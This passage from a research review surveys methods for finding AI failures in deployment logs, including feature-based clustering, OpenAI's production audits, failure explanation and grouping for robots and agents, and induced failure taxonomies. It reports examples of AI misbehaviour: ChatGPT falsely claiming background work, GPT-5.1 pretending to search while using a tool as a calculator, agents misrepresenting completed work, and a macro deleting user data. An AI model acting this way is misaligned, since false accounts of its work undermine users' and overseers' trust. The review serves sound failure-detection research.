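Suppose each of the four invented logs has three features. Log 1 has "leases", "housing" and "invents a detail", log 2 has "leases", "housing" and "claims an action", and log 3 has "blood tests", "health" and "invents a detail". Logs 1 and 2 share two of their four distinct features, so their similarity is 0.5. Logs 1 and 3 share one of five, so theirs is 0.2. With all features included, the logs about the same subject are still more similar. If the analyst keeps only features about the assistant's conduct, the similarity of logs 1 and 2 drops to 0 and that of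 logs 1 and 3 rises to 1.

Jiang and colleagues tried this filtering on 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time and distance. An embedding model that accepts instructions also grouped them by subject, even when told to group by reasoning style. When the researchers kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the groups reflected how people had written the solutions. Solutions in one group used words like "first" and "then", those in another used "so" and "since" to explain steps, and those in a third went directly through the calculations.

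These groups were harder to recognise from their descriptions. Using only the descriptions, a language model assigned an average of 68% of each group's solutions to the correct group, compared with 78% for the ordinary embeddings. Style may have less distinct boundaries than subject matter.

A search example is more relevant to AI failures. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about such a problem, while the feature-based method returned a text that repeated the same few French words again and again. An engineer looking for failures needs the second kind of text, which may contain no mention of a problem.

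Filtering makes the search less open-ended because someone must name the kind of feature that matters, but features can also reveal patterns without a filter. Jiang and colleagues looked for features that occurred together unexpectedly in 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. Mathematical prompts with lists often occurred with responses that expressed hope, because many of the example answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to produce this sentence, and sometimes included it in answers to programming questions too. A language model that searched the same data directly did not find the pattern. The pattern came from training data, but an analyst could search deployment logs for unexpected combinations of prompts and responses in the same way.

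An earlier method, HypotheSAEs, trains the autoencoder on embeddings of whole texts and uses its features to suggest what predicts a label. In chat logs, the label could be a user's thumbs-down, but most conversations don't have one.

Feature-based methods can only find what their features represent. Jiang and colleagues had descriptions for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and they suggest the rest may be missing because the company that supplied the autoencoder removed many harmful features. Those might be the most useful ones for finding safety failures. The supplier's software also limited texts to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), far too few for a long agent trace.

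### What developers have found in production traffic

OpenAI has used changes in users' mood to decide which conversations to examine. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes language models that read past ChatGPT conversations and look for signs that the user was becoming upset or frustrated. Without being given a list of possible failures, the models then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, write a diagnosis, and group the diagnoses into common themes.

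The examples are specific enough to act on. ChatGPT told one user that it was working in the background and would deliver a result later, which it could not do. Another user made an ambiguous request, and ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted entire rows, so the user lost data. In a third conversation, it ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. None of those replies looked like a failure on its own, so checking replies individually could easily have missed the pattern.

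Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, so mood is a useful but rough filter. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of the selected ones would, and the judges would have to reject the remaining 98%. More capable judges did better on a test set labelled by human experts, but problems were unusually common in that set, so the results do not show how many false alarms the judges raise in ordinary traffic. Sheahan also presents chosen examples and comparisons between models, but does not list the clusters or their sizes.

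Users can also become frustrated when the system has not failed. In Anthropic's pilot, researchers at Oxford found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, which may be the right response. A group at Stanford found that friction was common and often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. A more serious problem for failure discovery is that users who believe a false answer have no reason to become upset. Wu's fabricated news digest could have passed unnoticed for that reason.

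In a later OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each sampled conversation off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and ran an automated audit on the replies to find kinds of misbehaviour not already on OpenAI's list.

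The researchers knew of only one significant new kind of failure from this period, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browsing tool as a calculator while acting as if it had performed a search. The audit would have found this behaviour before the model's release, but the researchers established that after release, when they already knew about it. An audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kinds of failure. Both results depend on the audit's ability to recognise unfamiliar failures, and one fairly common example is little evidence of that ability.

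Sample size sets another limit. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure that occurs in 3 of every 100,000. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, even a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Clustering needs larger samples, because it takes several cases to form a group.

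Agents are harder to study this way because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a language model imitate the tools' responses. When this simulator had access to the original session, the code and other aids, a second model trying to identify the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. It therefore seems possible to replay some deployment logs realistically, at least for a developer that has saved the state of the code.

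Researchers outside these companies rarely have such logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute by having five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of its conversations. They compared the rates of 19 known kinds of failure in these replies with the rates in production. For three recent models, the estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

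## Explaining each failure before grouping it

Suppose a language model read each of the four invented logs about leases and blood tests before any clustering, and wrote one sentence about what went wrong. It would write something like "The assistant described content that the document did not contain" for two of the logs, and for the other two it would write that the assistant claimed an action it could not perform. Clustering these sentences would give the groups an engineer wants.

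A failure explanation is a short statement of why one run failed. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an earlier system for finding mistakes in single answers, took a similar approach because embeddings of the prompts alone mixed different kinds of error.

Two systems take this approach, one for robot and dashcam recordings and one for software agents. Both start from runs already known to have failed, so neither would find silent failures like those in Wu's assistant. The developers tested neither system on logs from deployed AI.

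### Explaining video recordings

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal start with videos in which the moment of failure is known. Many neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they select a few before asking a model for an explanation. They embed the frames with CLIP, the model that Domino uses for photographs, and compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Starting from the failure frame, the method moves backwards to the nearest frame that differs enough from the last one it kept:

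next frame = max { j < i : sim(j, i) < τ }.

Here, i is the last frame kept and τ is a chosen threshold. The method repeats this step back to the start of a fixed window, then works forwards from the failure in the same way. If a robot holds a pot still for twenty seconds and then drops it, the method may keep one frame of the wait and several of the fall.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that accepts images and text, then describes the scene and the robot's behaviour and infers a plausible cause. For the robot arm videos, it also receives the task and the robot's planned actions, which help it distinguish a bad plan from a failed movement.

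A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, groups the explanations without using embeddings or k-means. It generates a name, a description and keywords for each cluster, and also sets the number of clusters. Because the result depends on the prompt's wording, Gupta and colleagues have the model rephrase the prompt, generate a candidate set of clusters from each version, and merge the candidates into one taxonomy.

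Merging several candidate groupings resembles consensus k-means, but a language model does the merging. It produces no table of how often two failures were grouped together, so an analyst can't see which groups are stable.

Finally, o4-mini assigns each explanation to the clusters that fit best and flags any that fit none as outliers. K-means would assign those to a cluster anyway. Keeping outliers separate is useful because a new kind of failure may first appear among them.

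### Results on robot failures

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on RoboFail, a dataset of 100 simulated videos of kitchen tasks and 30 videos of a real robot arm. *REFLECT* (2023) introduced the dataset along with a system for explaining and correcting robot failures. Experts wrote a reason for each failure and defined eight failure modes.

A language model judged that Gemini's explanation agreed with the expert's for 76% of the simulated videos and 57% (17 of 30) of the real ones. With so few real videos, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 39% to 73%. Selecting frames by their content worked better than sampling them at fixed intervals, which at best reached 69% on the simulated videos and 43% on the real ones.

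Errors in the explanations limit how good any grouping can be. If the errors are independent, both explanations in a pair will be right 58% of the time for simulated failures (0.76²) and 32% of the time for real ones.

The results also show that similar wording is a poor sign of a correct explanation. Two explanations can describe the same mug in the same words but give different reasons for its fall. On the real videos, Cosmos-Reason1-7B's explanations had the highest average cosine similarity to the experts' (0.69), but the judge accepted only 13% of them. Gemini's had the lowest similarity of the five models tested (0.63) and the highest acceptance rate.

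To compare the discovered clusters with the expert modes, Gupta and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity Sᵢⱼ of each cluster i and expert mode j from 0 to 1. With L clusters and N expert modes, they calculated

precision = (1/L) Σᵢ maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ

coverage = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ.

Precision is high when every cluster closely matches some expert mode, and coverage is high when every expert mode closely matches some cluster. A combined score is the harmonic mean of the two.

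For comparison, they ran the topic-modelling method BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022) on the same explanations. BERTopic embeds documents, clusters the embeddings and picks out words characteristic of each cluster. In a second version, a language model named and described BERTopic's clusters.

| Method | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| BERTopic with a language model | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
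| One candidate taxonomy (average of four) | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| Merged taxonomy | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

The merged taxonomy did best, but a single candidate scored slightly below the stronger version of BERTopic, so the advantage comes from merging. Plain BERTopic may also have been poorly set up, since its keywords included "the" and "to", which analysts usually filter out.

Vague clusters can score well. BERTopic's two largest groups held 79 of the 100 simulated failures, and the language model named them "Robot planning failures" and "Robot task failures". Those names would help an engineer very little, yet the BERTopic version scored 0.875. The formulas allow one cluster to be the best match for several expert modes. If a judge gave a single cluster called "the robot failed" a similarity of 0.8 to all eight modes, precision, coverage and the combined score would all be 0.8.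 Perfect coverage means that every expert mode has a close match among the cluster descriptions, but the clusters may still contain the wrong videos.

Gupta and colleagues tested cluster assignment separately. Their method achieved an F1 score of 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for choosing the cluster with the most similar embedding. F1 combines the share of assignments that are correct with the share of correct assignments found. But assignment starts from the explanation, so a video with a wrong explanation can go to the cluster that fits that explanation and still be in the wrong group.

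Gupta and colleagues also applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos of human drivers' crashes and near misses in real traffic, as a substitute for failure logs from self-driving cars, which were not publicly available. The clusters included rear-end collisions and right-of-way violations, and resembled a list of crash types from the US Department of Transportation. However, o4-mini's training data probably included a great deal about car crashes, so the model could have produced familiar categories while relying little on the videos.

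The third dataset contained collisions between simulated robots and things in an office. These failures fell into less familiar groups, such as collisions involving glass doors or featureless walls. Researchers had previously identified some of these groups by hand. Gupta and colleagues also used the groups to choose new training data and to warn of failures.

### How ProbeAgent groups failures by cause

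Huang and colleagues' ProbeAgent works with text and uses embeddings to group failures, which it collects from generated tests. Starting from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks, it built 347 test environments and collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and the software around it. In the main set of 16 combinations, five of the starting tasks produced about 94% of the groups, so the range of work was narrower than one might assume from these totals.

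For each failure, GPT-5.6-sol writes a summary and an explanation with four parts: the wrong or missing action, the stage of the task, the condition that triggered the error, and the action that would have corrected it. A run with several errors produces several failure records.

The embedding of this text is φ(r). Every text describes an agent failing at something, so all the embeddings have much in common and even unrelated failures look similar. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract the average embedding, φ̄, and rescale the result to length 1:

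ψ(r) = (φ(r) − φ̄) / ‖φ(r) − φ̄‖

sim(r, r′) = ψ(r) · ψ(r′).

Suppose two embeddings are (10, 1) and (10, −1), so their average is (10, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting the average removes the 10 they share and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The researchers had sorted 12 failures by hand into three modes. Average similarity was 0.05 higher within modes than between them, and centring the embeddings in this way increased that difference to 0.16.

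The method next decides which pairs of failures to link. An LLM judge, again GPT-5.6-sol, reads a sample of pairs and decides whether each pair has the same cause. These decisions set two thresholds:

- The upper threshold is the lowest similarity above which the judge called at least 90% of the sampled pairs the same.
- The lower threshold is the highest similarity below which it called at least 98% of them different.

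ProbeAgent links every pair above the upper threshold, which was 0.57 for the 1,244 failures, and leaves pairs below the lower threshold unlinked. The judge decides whether to link a pair between the thresholds if one failure is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Otherwise, the pair stays unlinked.

Links alone can produce long chains. If failure A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three end up connected even if A and C have little in common. ProbeAgent therefore requires every group K with more than one member to satisfy

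d_in(K) − d_out(K) ≥ μ,

where d_in is the average similarity of all pairs inside the group, d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside it, and μ is a chosen margin. If a group fails this test, the method removes its weakest links one by one until the group splits, then tests the parts.

For example, suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.70, B and C 0.60, and A and C 0.50, with all three pairs linked. The average is 0.60. If the closest outside failure has a similarity of 0.57 to C and is far from A and B, the gap is 0.03. The method keeps this group if μ is 0.02. If μ is 0.05, it removes the link between A and C and then the one between B and C. A and B stay together, with a gap of 0.10, and C becomes a group of one. This happens even if the judge classified B and C as having the same cause.

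Finally, GPT-5.6-sol writes a description of each group and checks that it fits every member and none of the 15 nearest failures outside the group. In the main analysis, 536 of the 565 groups received a description that passed.

### What each part contributes

Huang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing or changing them one at a time on 961 failures, with μ at 0.05. They measured accuracy on failures withheld from the grouping. GPT-5.6-sol read the descriptions and assigned each withheld failure to a group, or to none. It then compared each assigned failure with the first member of its group to judge whether the two had the same cause. Accuracy is the share of assignments that this comparison confirmed.

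| Version | Agreement | Groups | Pairs sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.8% | 505 | 7,449 |
| No rule on group similarity | 78.0% | 23 | 7,449 |
| Fixed thresholds | 90.8% | 500 | 6,789 |
| One threshold, no doubtful pairs | 92.1% | 500 | 0 |

The group rule matters because without it, chains of links joined 650 of the 961 failures into one group, which would be useless to a developer whatever its score. A second evaluation gave similar results, with 91.4% agreement when the rule was used and 70.7% when it wasn't.

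The judge's decisions on doubtful pairs made no measurable difference to accuracy. A single similarity threshold scored 92.1% without those decisions, and the 0.3-point difference is far smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations of the version without the rule. Dropping this step would save a developer with many logs thousands of model calls.

The agreement score also favours small groups. In a group of one, the first member is the failure that the description was written for, whereas in a group of 650 it may be unlike most of the others. This bias could explain some of the fall from 91.8% to 78.0%.

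The agreement rate excludes failures that the model assigned to no group. If the model placed only 100 of 240 withheld failures and confirmed 92 of those placements, agreement would be 92%, even though 140 failures matched no group.

### Discovery or fragmentation

The 264 failures with the fixed label "incomplete" fell into 163 of ProbeAgent's groups. The label may be so vague that it covers many distinct causes, or the method may have put failures with the same cause into different groups. The number of groups with only one failure suggests that the second explanation accounts for much of the spread.

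| Failures and margin | Groups | Groups of one | Larger groups | Failures in larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 961, μ = 0.05 | 505 | 381 (75%) | 124 | 580 (60%) |
| 1,244, μ = 0.02 | 565 | 361 (64%) | 204 | 883 (71%) |

Most of the 505 groups contain only one failure, although most failures belong to larger groups. If a failure mode must occur in more than one run, at most 124 groups qualify. The true number may be lower because some of these groups may contain little more than repeats of one task. ProbeAgent ran each test three times and built new tests to reproduce errors it had already seen.

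The categories "instruction violation" and "verification failure" also spread over 107 and 102 groups, so the scattering is not specific to "incomplete". Almost any broad category would spread over many groups, because with 505 groups for 961 failures, the average group has 1.9 members.

The number of groups depends heavily on the margin. For the 961 failures, it ranges from 23 without the rule to 665 with μ at 0.20, and only 38 of those 665 groups have more than one member. The agreement score is little help in choosing a margin. On the larger set, it was 89.3% with μ at 0.05 and 88.5% with μ at 0.02, though the 0.05 setting produced 94 more groups.

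Some descriptions include details that should not matter. One group of four failures covers agents that keep researching and never create the required file, but only when it is a JSON file. An agent that never created a CSV file would not fit this description and might need a second group, even though the same repair could fix both. Huang and colleagues themselves use missing CSV and JSON files as an example of one error in two settings.

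Some failure modes are rare, though. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined how many of 3,211 failed runs researchers needed to read before they had seen every label in its taxonomy. Samples of 50 runs contained all 17 broader categories, but on average only 81% of the 26 most specific labels. Samples of 500 contained 95%, and a few labels were so rare that even samples of 2,000 did not always include them. A group of one in ProbeAgent could therefore be the first example of a real failure mode. But ProbeAgent's 381 groups of one far outnumber the 26 labels, although the comparison is imperfect because a fixed list of labels can't grow as more failures arrive.

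If the groups of one were mostly rare failure modes, many should gain members as the collection grows. With μ at 0.05, their share was 75% in both the collection of 961 failures and the collection of 1,244. This is only weak evidence of fragmentation, because the larger collection included more agents, which could have brought new kinds of failure.

The most convincing distinctions are between types of failure that each have several examples and need different fixes, such as planning a step without taking it and stopping before delivering a file. Groups with only one failure are better treated as unmatched until more cases appear.

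### When the explanation is plausible but wrong

Both systems depend on explanations that a model writes after reading a record of the failure. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether models can identify the step that caused a failure. They used coding agents on a benchmark, where they could restore the state of the software after any step and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of attempts that succeed estimates

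V(hₜ) = P(success when the agent continues after step t).

If a step caused the failure, V should fall at that step. In one run, an agent succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts continued from just before a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code, and in none of 32 continued from just after it.

Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations each. Four OpenAI models separately read the traces and marked the first mistake. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps. The models picked the step with the largest fall in only 7 of 188 answers. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also found a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs.

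A human annotator marked a mistake in only one of the ten successful runs, but was not clearly better at finding causes. V did not fall at 5 of the 10 human-marked steps that the researchers tested.

These results come from a stricter test than grouping requires, because grouping doesn't depend on finding the exact step. The models often marked a step where the agent stated or acted on its wrong diagnosis, some steps after adopting it. An explanation such as "the agent repaired the wrong class" could still be correct. Even the researchers' own measurements identified the exact step in only 28% of simulated repeats.

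A more serious difficulty is that many failures have no single cause. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the decline. Two such runs could contain the same errors and still end up in different groups if the model's explanations cited different errors.

Failed runs also contain many mistakes that did not cause the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed benchmark runs and found 381, or about 7.6 per run. Agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than the one critical error in each run. A model asked to explain a failure therefore has several believable candidates. The best method in the paper's comparison chose the same critical step as human annotators in 34% of cases on average, and in 24% on the longest coding runs.

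High scores on planted errors can be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined benchmarks with errors planted in agent runs. On one benchmark, a simple classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs by judging each step only by its own words. On another, a similar classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. A method for explaining failures therefore needs to be tested on natural failures too.

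Random errors in the explanations scatter similar failures and create extra groups of one, while consistent errors can create a false group. If a model tends to cite missing verification whenever the cause is unclear, it will give unrelated failures nearly identical explanations, and those failures will form a tight, well-described cluster. The tightness of a cluster is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are right.

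Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "plausible but incorrect explanations" and suggest checking causes in simulation. Huang and colleagues already check some of ProbeAgent's explanations by running the same agent on new tasks.

### When one model builds and scores the groups

GPT-5.6-sol performs almost every step of ProbeAgent: it explains the failures, judges pairs, writes the descriptions, assigns withheld failures and confirms those assignments. The 91.8% agreement therefore largely measures the model's consistency with itself. If the model regularly confuses two causes, it can make the same mistake when forming a group and when scoring that group. Gupta and colleagues used different models to write and judge explanations, but o4-mini both built their taxonomy and rated its similarity to the expert one.

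A model used as a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, which can raise scores considerably. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family.

Using a judge from another company helps only partly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On one dataset, the judges were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is roughly

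n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these three, it is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4. Adding less accurate open models to a larger panel of leading models increased the independent information, because the two kinds of model tended to make different mistakes. The models were judging preferences, so the correlation could differ when they judge causes of failure.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how AI agents work together, kept discovery and scoring more separate. The researchers used k-means to cluster descriptions of failures into 16 themes, then mapped the themes to four stages of a conversation. A separate language model, which was not given the cluster labels, then checked each run for problems at those stages. The researchers compared its results with the judgments of three experts working blind.

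Some evidence also favours language model judges. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) asked people and models to look at a group of documents, infer what they had in common, and decide whether other documents belonged. The best models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. This supports using a model to assign failures to groups that already have clear descriptions. It is less relevant to explaining failures, because a document's topic is usually visible in the text, while the cause of a failure may not be.

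ProbeAgent's human evaluation gives some independent support for its descriptions. Huang and colleagues took 30 withheld failures that the model had assigned to groups, and paired each with its group's description and with one from a similar group. Two annotators separately judged all 60 pairs without knowing which description the model had chosen. One accepted 28 of the 30 assigned descriptions and the other accepted 26, an average of 90.0%. Each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives, or 83.3%.

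The descriptions therefore usually fit the failures and are often specific enough to exclude similar ones. But the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for one annotator's 25 rejections out of 30 is wide, at about 66% to 93%. The sample also left out failures the model had not assigned to any group.

The evaluation also can't show whether the groups are too small, because a group containing one failure would pass if its description were accurate. The alternatives that annotators did not reject are more informative. In those cases, the annotator either thought another group's description also fitted or could not tell. A direct test would give annotators pairs of failures from different single-failure groups and ask whether the same repair would fix both.

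## Inducing a failure taxonomy and comparing it with expert ones

ProbeAgent sorted 1,244 failures into 565 groups, far more than anyone could keep in mind while reading a log. A taxonomy should be short enough for people to use and clear enough for different people to apply consistently. Experts have written several taxonomies of AI agent failures by reading traces. A newer system, AdaMAST, uses language models to write one from an agent's own traces.

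### How experts build a taxonomy

MAST (2025), the standard list of failures for multi-agent systems, has 14 failure modes in three categories: poor specification (such as unclear roles), misalignment between agents, and failure to check the result. Its dataset contains over 1,600 annotated traces from benchmark tasks. The kappa of 0.88 that later papers quote comes from only 15 traces, which three people labelled independently, so it provides little evidence about the rarer modes.

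Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, derived nine failure categories from failed runs. Their dataset has 170 runs, of which 42 came from Flash, an agent that diagnoses incidents in production cloud services, and the rest from benchmarks. Annotators marked every failure in a run, described each in a few words, and merged related descriptions into categories. They finalized the list when further runs contained no new kinds of failure. Three people independently labelled 30 of the runs, and their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.89.

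Annotating a run took 20 to 24 minutes on average, depending on its source, or 62.5 hours for all 170 runs. That total counts each run once, so it excludes the time spent on repeated labelling.

More detailed labels take longer to produce. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had four experts mark every error in 148 benchmark runs, using a list of 20 categories. Annotating each run, including four rounds of checking, took nearly two hours, or about 275 hours in total. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, annotated 2,790 benchmark runs with the help of language models, and each of their seven experts still spent over 300 hours.

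Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, but unlike the other teams, they measured it by having reviewers check existing labels. The reviewers changed the labels for 5.3% of the steps in one part of the dataset and 5.6% in the other. People who see a label may accept it even if they would not have chosen it. Also, only 575 of the 1,987 steps contain an error, so if all the changes concerned those steps, reviewers changed the labels of almost a fifth of them.

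### Failures that a list's authors never saw

The nine AgentRx categories show how much a failure taxonomy depends on the systems studied. A safety policy or access restriction that blocked the agent was the critical failure in 20.5% of the Magentic-One runs, but in none from Flash or τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for a shop. Missing information from the user was critical in a third of the τ-bench runs and in none from Magentic-One. A team that studied only Flash and τ-bench could have stopped finding new kinds of failure without ever needing a category for blocked actions.

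Barke and colleagues tested their frozen list of nine failure labels on 45 runs from other datasets. Annotators gave each critical failure one of those nine labels, so the test was unlikely to reveal a type of failure missing from the list.

A taxonomy can miss failures that occur only in kinds of systems it wasn't based on. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people and keep private information from one another. It matches its failure modes to the nearest ones in MAST and marks some as "native" because they can't occur without separate owners, private information or isolated environments. Three MAST modes have no counterpart in the paper's list: losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating a step. All three require the agents to share one process.

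Even in ordinary multi-agent systems, a failure may fit an expert taxonomy poorly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches two of its three case studies to MAST. In the third, agents anchored on a midpoint when they were supposed to reach a consensus, and no single MAST entry clearly covered this.

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, argue that no general list can solve this problem. Failures tied to a role exist only once a system has that role, and identifying failures tied to a subject requires knowledge of it. For example, a programming agent may take the best-looking option at each step when the problem requires comparing whole combinations of steps. Several of these researchers had worked on MAST, and they designed AdaMAST to add what MAST lacked.

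### How AdaMAST builds a taxonomy

AdaMAST calls each named failure mode a code and puts it on one of three axes, according to where the repair belongs.

| Axis | What needs repair | Example of a code |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software around the agents | The run ends before the task is complete |
| Role | The job of one agent or phase | A coordinator merges conflicting answers |
| Domain | Knowledge of the task | A derivation breaks a physical law |

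A language model first analyses a sample of traces to describe the subject, its common errors and the roles the agents play. A simple program also searches the traces for signs of trouble such as loops, refusals and tool errors.

The model then proposes candidate codes for each axis separately, in two passes, and merges the results. Next, it removes duplicates across the axes, rejects codes without evidence and looks for gaps. In 203 recorded uses of this process, the median number of codes per list fell from 24 to 20. Fifteen lists grew, because the last check can also add codes.

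Finally, four language models test the taxonomy on five unseen traces. They look for errors separately, keep those that at least two models found, and assign each error to an axis and a code. They can discuss disagreements about codes for up to two rounds. AdaMAST accepts the taxonomy if the average kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75 and a measure of coverage reaches 0.70. Otherwise, it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

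This test is weaker than the kappa suggests. It measures agreement on the broad area of a failure, so two models that choose different codes in the same area count as agreeing. The models have also already agreed on which errors to label, which removes one of the main sources of disagreement. And because AdaMAST stops at the first successful round, five unusually clear traces could be enough to pass.

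Agreement on exact causes is harder to reach. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models given the same inputs and definitions could disagree about the specific cause of a failure, but the models saw only the system's final response and the correct answer.

### What is still fixed in advance

Nobody writes AdaMAST's codes or labels its traces by hand, but people decided in advance on the three axes, the agreement threshold and the signs of trouble that the program looks for. The instructions give solver, checker, refiner and coordinator as examples of roles, though the model can find others. For the system and domain axes, the model also lists likely failures before it searches individual traces for evidence of them, so only the role codes come entirely from the traces.

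AdaMAST keeps a suggested code only if it finds evidence to support it. This filters out baseless suggestions, but the suggestions still influence which errors are found. Failed runs usually contain many errors, so a model looking for a particular kind will often find an example and may miss errors it wasn't looking for. MAST and TRAIL may also have been in the training data of GPT-5.4-mini, which wrote the codes.

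Wang and colleagues relied more on people. Three language models explained only errors that experts had already confirmed, software clustered the explanations, and people edited the clusters into 18 faults in six families. This reduces the risk of building a category from errors that never happened, but it takes thousands of hours of expert work.

### The comparison with experts on TRAIL

To test whether the induced codes match human judgments, Cemri and colleagues used 117 TRAIL traces from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants. AdaMAST produced 29 codes without using the experts' labels. Four language models then labelled the traces twice under the same instructions, once with TRAIL's own 20 categories and once with the induced codes.

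The two vocabularies have different entries, so the researchers compared them on TRAIL's three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system execution. Agreement with the experts was 0.516 for TRAIL's categories and 0.682 (95% confidence interval 0.608 to 0.754) for the induced codes.

The original categories did worse, which is surprising because the experts had used them to label the traces. One reason may be that some categories are hard to tell apart. TRAIL puts "goal deviation" under planning and "instruction non-compliance" under reasoning, but an agent that drifts from its task could fit either. A model that confuses the two also gets the broad area wrong. AdaMAST's advantage could therefore come partly from weaknesses in this particular expert list.

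The score also depends on how many of the four models must report an area before it counts. The table gives the induced codes' agreement with the experts.

| Models required | Four different models | Four copies of GPT-5.4 | Different models, with cited evidence and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.625 | 0.761 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.307 | 0.563 | 0.645 |

The main comparison used the first setting, in which a report from a single model is enough. Cemri and colleagues give no scores for TRAIL's categories under the stricter settings, so it is unclear whether the induced codes would still score higher there. They obtained the paper's highest headline figure, 0.725, with a procedure they applied only to the induced codes.

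Comparing labels only by broad area misses many disagreements. Misreading a tool's output and misunderstanding the problem are both reasoning errors, so a model that assigns one label where the experts assigned the other still counts as agreeing with them. When the researchers compared labels on TRAIL's 20 specific categories, kappa fell to about 0.34.

### What an overlap of 0.14 means

Cemri and colleagues also compared taxonomies for six domains, including competitive programming, science questions and a simulated marketplace. The average Jaccard similarity, computed over codes instead of features, was 0.14, which they take as evidence that different systems need different taxonomies.

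Two lists can share a quarter of their codes and still have an overlap of only 0.14. If each list has 20 codes and 5 appear in both, their Jaccard similarity is 5/35, or 0.14.

Some of the differences are clearly real. An agent that answers physics questions can violate a physical law, and one that trades in a marketplace can misjudge its bargaining position. Neither failure has an obvious equivalent in the other setting.

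Other differences may come from wording or level of detail. One taxonomy has a code called "premature termination" and another has "premature reasoning truncation". Both describe an agent that stops too early, but a strict comparison would count them as different. When the researchers translated all six taxonomies into a fixed set of general failures, such as looping and running out of context, the average overlap rose to 0.50. For the system codes alone, it was 0.47.

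AdaMAST's design also lowers the overlap by calling for separate role and domain codes, which make up 91 of the 126 codes in the six final taxonomies. The lists for science questions and the marketplace overlapped perfectly on the system axis, where each had six codes. If they shared those six and none of their other 18 codes, their overall similarity would be 6/24, or 0.25.

A better test would build a taxonomy from each of two separate sets of traces from the same system and measure how much the two taxonomies overlap. If that overlap were 0.8, an overlap of 0.14 between domains would mostly reflect real differences. If it were 0.2, much of the difference between domains could come from how the model happened to name and divide the failures. Cemri and colleagues built taxonomies from repeated runs on one mathematics benchmark, but they report the taxonomies' sizes, not their overlap.

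### Consistent, recognised or new

Interpreting these results as evidence that AdaMAST finds failures that experts miss involves three separate claims: that annotators apply a code consistently, that experts recognise the failure it names, and that experts had previously missed it.

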